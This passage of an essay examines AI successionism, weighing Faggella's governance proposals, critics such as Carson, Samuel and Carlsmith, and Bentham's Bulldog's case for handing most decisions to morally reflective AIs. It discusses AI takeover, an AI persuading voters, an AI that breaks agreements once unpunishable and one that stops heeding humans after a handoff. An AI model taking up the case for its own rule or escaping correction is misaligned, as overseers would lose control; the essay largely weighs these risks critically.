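The matrix also leaves out time. Bengio is in B2, but Faggella describes him as open to an eventual, much more gradual ascension. Since Faggella might reach B3 by way of B2, the two could support the same policies for fifty years. But B3 would include both someone who wants a successor by 2030 and someone who would wait a thousand years, and they would disagree on almost everything a government has to decide.

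### Slowing down is easier than steering

Countries that disagree about where AI development should lead can still agree to slow down. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while the other races. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 1 + 3*p* points from holding back and 2 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections could help a lot, because each country mainly needs evidence that the other is keeping its word.

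If the prize for racing alone rises from 3 points to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. That is better than the 1 + 3*p* from slowing down, whatever the rival does, so inspection achieves nothing without penalties. Faggella's claim that nations seek unassailable power suggests the higher prize, while his claim that a war over AGI could kill everyone suggests the lower one. A slowdown depends on governments coming to believe the second claim. Chatham House thinks lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. Faggella similarly told Koetsier that ChatGPT had made some impression but people would need a bigger shock.

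Shared fear is not enough for steering, because someone has to choose a direction. Suppose governments vote on the matrix's three columns, preservation, progression and ascension. If each government prefers the columns nearest its own, and neither preservation nor ascension has a majority, progression would beat each of them with the help of the other's supporters. Faggella could accept that for a while. But Vox is probably right that the average person would find the successionists' answers repugnant, in which case preservation might win. The fair and democratic steering process he says he hopes for would probably steer away from a successor. He could reply that public debate will change people's minds, but he would have to accept the result if it didn't.

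His interviews with governance experts raise the same difficulty. The Emerj essay cites chemical weapons agreements as a limited precedent for monitoring AI. Irakli Beridze, who directs the AI and robotics center of UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, doubts the comparison. As Faggella summarizes Beridze's reasons in *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?*, chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and ultimately unwanted, while advanced AI is general-purpose, improving quickly and desirable to everyone. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also finds traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI, and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

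Beridze's contrast is convincing for AI tools but less so for a successor, since hardly any government wants a machine that would replace it. In that respect a successor is more like nerve gas than a chatbot, and a ban would be the easiest treaty to negotiate. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a successor from an extremely good tool, which may be impossible if the same system could serve as either.

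International bodies have so far come closer to Faggella's transparency goal than to his North Star. In July 2026 the UN opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). A dialogue can help governments compare concerns, but it gives nobody the power to inspect a data center. The Millennium Project's *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), from a panel that included Bengio, makes a stronger proposal, calling for a General Assembly session on AGI and a global observatory to track relevant research and give early warnings. Such an observatory would do much of the monitoring Faggella wants, but it would not require any agreement about what should come after humanity.

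### Who would certify a successor?

Faggella does not say in either of his governance essays who would decide whether a particular mind was worthy. His council of nations would rule on which enhancements to explore, but approving a brain implant is a much smaller decision than choosing which mind should rule the planet next.

Every possible judge of whether an AI is a worthy successor has a flaw. The developer would have investors to satisfy and a rival to beat. A council with permanent seats for powerful countries might consist largely of those that had built the AI. Independent scientists could measure the AI's abilities but not its consciousness. A worldwide vote would best fit the word "gladly" in Faggella's definition, but a superintelligent AI might be able to talk voters into anything. The AI itself might understand the question better than any human, but it would have the most to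 gain from being judged worthy.

Perhaps nobody would get to choose. Researchers at Forethought have discussed both voting rules for a US-led AGI coalition and whether the first developer could become a de facto world government. Faggella takes that second possibility seriously. He ends "We Unite or We Fight" with the story that Alexander the Great, when asked on his deathbed who should have his kingdom, replied "To the strongest", and he comments that Alexander was right.

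If there is a choice about handing control to a machine, approval should be hard to get, because an unworthy machine approved by mistake may never give up control, while a worthy one rejected by mistake can apply again in ten years. This favors several separate judges, each with a veto. In *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, Faggella writes that the policy scholar Xue Lan already sees AGI governance as a network of overlapping layers, with roles for the UN, companies, safety institutes and industry associations. Suppose five bodies each had a 20 percent chance of approving an unworthy candidate. If their errors were independent, all five would approve it about once in 3,000 cases. But if each had an 80 percent chance of approving a worthy candidate, it would pass only about a third of the time.

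But the five bodies' errors would be correlated, because all five would probably rely on the same few theories of consciousness. If those theories were wrong, all five could mistakenly approve the Builder.

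## Where other thinkers disagree

A panel of judges is worth setting up only if people might one day want to approve an AI successor. Brad Carson, the former congressman who spoke at the New York symposium, doesn't see why they should. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he told the audience, according to Vox, and he insisted that a future in which AI is "just a tool for us" is still possible.

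### Keeping the future human

People who don't share Carson's wish can easily dismiss it. His claim that AI could remain a tool is harder for Faggella to answer, because Faggella's argument requires that lasting human control not be an option. If machines with no aims of their own could cure diseases and run factories, people would get most of what they want from AI and give up very little. Faggella calls the hope of permanent human rule the "eternal hominid kingdom". *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), uses the same phrase for the opposite of a worthy successor. But Carson doesn't need to claim that human rule could last forever, because if AI could stay a tool for even two hundred years, nobody would have to choose an heir now.

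Carson's option depends on restraint, but the race between laboratories favors machines that plan and act alone. If such a machine turned out to have feelings, owning it would be hard to defend, so the option also depends on facts about machine consciousness that nobody can yet check.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, criticizes the comparison between humans and their successors. Samuel argues that value "isn't dispensed from some cosmic vantage point" but is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". On this view, it makes no sense to call a successor more valuable than humanity without saying to whom.

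Samuel doesn't want humanity to stay exactly as it is, though. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo urges people to "remain profoundly human", which Samuel takes to mean using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. Samuel finds this insufficient, because "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming changed our diet and the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are now changing how we pay attention. Samuel calls for a braver humanism that helps people decide which changes to welcome and which to refuse.

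Faggella has an answer to the question "valuable to whom?" In New York he compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. On this view, a conscious successor would be valuable to itself. Samuel could accept this and still ask why the rest of us should act on it, since something can matter enormously to someone else without obliging us to provide it.

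The writer who imagined llamas replacing chimps objects on more personal grounds. People prefer their own families to strangers, and would not let a brother be replaced by someone kinder. The same writer might still accept a faithful simulation that ran human descent at enormous speed and then repopulated the Earth with the result, if it had no bugs and everyone inside it lived a full life. For this writer, what matters is that each generation endorses the next, and that children count for themselves and not only as a means to better grandchildren. The objection is therefore not to silicon or speed.

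Another critic from the AI safety world objects to the concept of potentia itself. The critic argues that people keep proposing a single word for the ultimate source of value, and that maximizing what it names leads to absurd results. On one standard mathematical measure, for example, complexity is greatest in random noise. The critic thinks Faggella avoids this problem only by coining a new word. The critic also imagines a nature lover being offered a plastic forest that has more of every quality she can name. She can't be sure that nothing is missing, because she can't finish her list.

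Anyone who designs a replacement for humanity from a list of valuable traits will leave out whatever they forgot to write down, and Faggella lists two traits. This problem remains despite the obvious reply that plastic is a bad way to improve a forest. Taller trees, more birds and no mosquitoes might be an improvement, especially in a logged forest.

### Successors on other terms

Several of Faggella's guests accept that something may follow present-day humanity but disagree with him about what it should be. Martin Rees is the closest to him. In an interview excerpted by The Marginalian (2017), Rees said human culture now drives evolution, so a posthuman intelligence "might be made by us ourselves", and he hoped our successors would understand the world better. In The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025), Faggella summarizes Rees's view of humanity as a stepping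 stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors. Rees would regard wasting the chance of a far more diverse future as a greater tragedy than losing our species.

The episode's title makes consciousness the condition for stepping aside. If that were the only condition, the Lotus, the blissful machine that never changes, would qualify. But the Lotus would lack the understanding and diversity Rees hopes for, so he probably wants much the same kind of mind as Faggella.

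Knowledge is another candidate for what should outlast us. In *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*, Faggella interviewed Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta and wrote *A Thousand Brains*. An AGI that preserved knowledge would have a practical advantage over a conscious successor, since people could check whether it was succeeding by asking it to prove a theorem or explain the French Revolution. But the unfeeling Builder could do those things too. Faggella wouldn't be content with a library on a dead planet, though someone who values knowledge for its own sake might be.

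In a conversation with Faggella on The Trajectory, Emmett Shear pictures AGI as a living system, a new kind of cell that joins the tissue of intelligent life. The analogy is appealing because cells in a healthy body depend on one another and none of them rules. It fits badly with open-ended expansion, since cells that keep growing regardless of their neighbors form a tumor. A good AGI would therefore need restraint, which isn't among the traits Faggella wants in a worthy successor. But the analogy offers people less protection than it seems to. Bodies constantly kill cells they no longer need, so humanity might keep its place only while it is useful.

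Joe Carlsmith, a senior advisor at the funder Open Philanthropy who spoke in a personal capacity, sets aside the idea of a single successor. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Faggella says Carlsmith imagines a whole civilization growing wiser, with AI as a set of tools for clearer thinking and better philosophy. Carlsmith isn't calling for tighter human control. In *Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed the danger that an urge to control the future could make people resemble Stalin, and spoke about gentleness towards artificial minds.

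Carlsmith's proposal is the most difficult alternative for Faggella, because a wiser civilization might meet both of Faggella's requirements. Its people are conscious, which needs no new test to establish. A civilization also maintains itself and keeps producing new powers and experiences, as ours did with writing and recorded music. Faggella would presumably answer that human brains limit how far this can go, which would fit his doubt that upgraded humans could add much once AGI exists. He may be right, but a civilization that had spent two centuries getting wiser would be a better judge of that limit than we are.

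Bentham's Bulldog wants a handoff and makes the most detailed case for one. The essay is a personal guest post for the research group Forethought, written while the author was a visiting scholar there, and its argument rests on competence. AIs could be more virtuous than people because their makers can aim for virtue, whereas evolution was not directed at it. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to make decisions that no parliament could make in time. The AIs to trust would be morally reflective, meaning they would change their values in response to good arguments instead of locking in twenty-first-century moral beliefs.

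Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for letting AIs take over most decisions. People need strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs must be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and stable enough to change their minds only for good reasons. They must also be far more intelligent than humans and have already done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

The list doesn't include consciousness. Surgeons operate because they are skilled, and their lives needn't be worth more than their patients' lives. Similarly, the Builder could govern for the benefit of beings who feel, even if it isn't conscious itself, provided it reasoned well enough about ethics. This gives Faggella a reason for a better mind to rule, but the reason doesn't depend on that mind's moral worth.

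### Is it a bias to prefer our own species?

In 2015 Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds, according to Vox. History gives the charge some support, since many people once felt that their own race or sex mattered more, and moral progress has partly meant overruling that feeling. Being inborn wouldn't justify a preference for our own species, because most of us also have an inborn urge to hurt people who cross us, and we try to suppress it.

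The best defense of preferring humans is that the preference needn't be a judgment about worth. A mother who feeds her own son before a stranger's needn't think her son is more valuable. Shapiro likewise grants that nothing physical makes humans special and that no law of engineering keeps them superior to machines, yet he still rejects replacement. The successors also don't exist yet, so not building them wouldn't harm them the way neglecting a stranger harms the stranger. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that vast numbers of happy digital minds are worth creating anyway, and philosophers have disagreed about that for decades.

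Partiality toward humans seems a good reason not to build a replacement. It doesn't excuse mistreating digital minds once they exist, just as loving your own children doesn't excuse cruelty to other people's. It also weakens with distance: people care intensely about their grandchildren and hardly at all about whoever is alive in ten thousand years, who may not resemble us much more than an AI would. So partiality supports human control of the next few centuries much better than it supports a human claim on distant galaxies.

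In New York, Faggella replied by contrasting moral hopes tied to human chromosomes with "the cosmic questions". His reply assumes an impartial standpoint, which Samuel says does not exist. Each side can also explain the other's belief by its origins, though neither explanation shows that the belief is false. Evolution accounts for our attachment to our own kind, while *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that cultural evolution favors ideas that relieve a population's cognitive dissonance. Someone who builds AI and fears it might well be relieved to believe that its victory would be good.

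No observation could show that people *ought* to give up the preference, though a survey could measure how common it is, and living alongside lovable machines might weaken it. This dispute is about what counts as a reason, so people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the preference.

### Could people share the future with a successor?

*a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* distinguishes strong successionism, under which the destruction of human civilization would be acceptable, from a weaker form, under which AI dominance would be acceptable if people live on. Its example of the weaker form is the "maternal" AI proposed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

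Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while reflective AIs direct the rest of the cosmos. Most people have no plans for other galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach, so they would give up little. Faggella would give up little too, because the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in our galaxy alone, and a successor could expand almost without limit while leaving it to us. There is therefore hardly any reason for people to disappear on his own theory of value.

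The deal would be hard to enforce. Once the AIs held everything else, people would keep the solar system only as long as the AIs allowed it, which would leave them as dependent as the uploaded minds in Faggella's sugar cube. Dividing territory also wouldn't settle some disputes. If humans abused digital minds in their own territory, a morally serious AI could hardly consider it a local matter. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the deal would leave room for serious moral errors nearby, but thinks the rest of the universe is worth accepting that.

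Sharing power through elections would be harder still. Bentham's Bulldog thinks giving digital minds political rights might gradually bring about a good handoff, and cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. With one vote per mind, humans would lose control without anyone deciding to remove them. The essay presents this as faithful to the liberal tradition, but that tradition developed when voters couldn't be copied. If they could be, whoever owned the most computers might win the election.

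People might want to govern themselves even if an AI kept them comfortable. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a developer at a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The developer said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but it was better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for self-determination.

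Rejecting an AI successor also doesn't guarantee a place for people as they are now. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) points out that many in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but still want posthumans to supplant our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of us. For someone who declined to be transformed, the two outcomes might differ little.

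Evidence could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers can study whether a more capable AI keeps its agreements with weaker parties when it could profit by breaking them, and Bentham's Bulldog asks for good behavior in those cases. But an AI that keeps its agreements in a study might behave differently once nobody could punish it. Testing also can't settle whether a safe life without power would be good enough for people.

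### A transfer nobody can take back

Totalists in population ethics think the best world has the greatest total welfare, even if that means huge numbers of lives barely worth living. Critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the critical-level ideal might achieve about 1 percent of the possible value by totalist standards, while critical-level theorists might consider the totalist ideal worse than nothing. A successor that picked the wrong theory could therefore fill the galaxy with something of little or negative value.

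A mistaken handoff may be irreversible, which strengthens the case for waiting. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control can become irreversible too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That's true, but a handoff is riskier. If humans wait, they can always give an AI power later, but once they have done so, they would usually have to ask a stronger party to give it back.

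The argument from drift is better. Human values will change over thousands of years unless somebody locks them in, and we would be horrified if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. So our descendants' values may be alien to us whatever we do. Without intervention, the values that spread best will tend to win, and Bentham's Bulldog would prefer that values were chosen through careful reflection. Someone who cares about lineage can reply that there is a third possibility, gradual change in which each generation approves the next. That answer depends on people staying in charge for long enough.

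If no objective moral truth exists, Bentham's Bulldog thinks the AI should act like a parliament of moral theories, giving each theory seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. For example, totalists might get 50 percent of the seats, critical-level theorists 20 percent, and those who hold that actions should benefit particular people 30 percent. This is fairer than letting one theory decide everything, but nobody knows what people would believe after ideal reflection, so the AI would have to estimate the shares.

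The case for acting anyway depends heavily on guesses about the stakes, and a large enough guess can outweigh every reason for caution. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one, and that an unguided world, the likely result of keeping humans in control, would have less than a tenth of that. If the best world scores 100, the unguided one scores less than 1. A handoff with a 2 percent chance of the best world would then be the better bet, even if the other 98 percent of outcomes were worth nothing. But if a failed handoff could score minus 100, the chance of success would have to be about even. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence of alignment first and wouldn't take the 2 percent gamble.

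Bentham's Bulldog argues against letting AI advise while humans keep a veto, comparing it to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But chess games show who the better player is, and ethics has no equivalent test. An AI's superior ethical judgment would therefore be much harder to demonstrate, and a veto is most useful when nobody can be sure who the expert is. Bentham's Bulldog proposes surveys of professional philosophers and tests of philosophical skill, and suggests requiring the leading laboratories' AIs to agree on a plan. Requiring agreement would help against a company that built its own interests into its model, though the models, like the panel of judges, could all share the same error.

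If the handoff happens early, Bentham's Bulldog also wants a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. This would be valuable while people still ran the power stations and the courts. After that, it would work only if the AI chose to honor it, which would be least likely when people most needed to take back control.

Faggella's advice to keep revising our picture of good futures as we learn is sensible before a handoff, but it offers no protection afterwards if the successor stops listening. Better evidence about alignment could reduce that danger, and we might learn something from history about how often human institutions lock in their mistakes. But evidence can't settle how many dissenters it is acceptable to overrule forever. If, as Faggella expects, people never agree on preferable futures, requiring agreement would rule out any handoff,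 but without that requirement some people could permanently take away everyone else's say.
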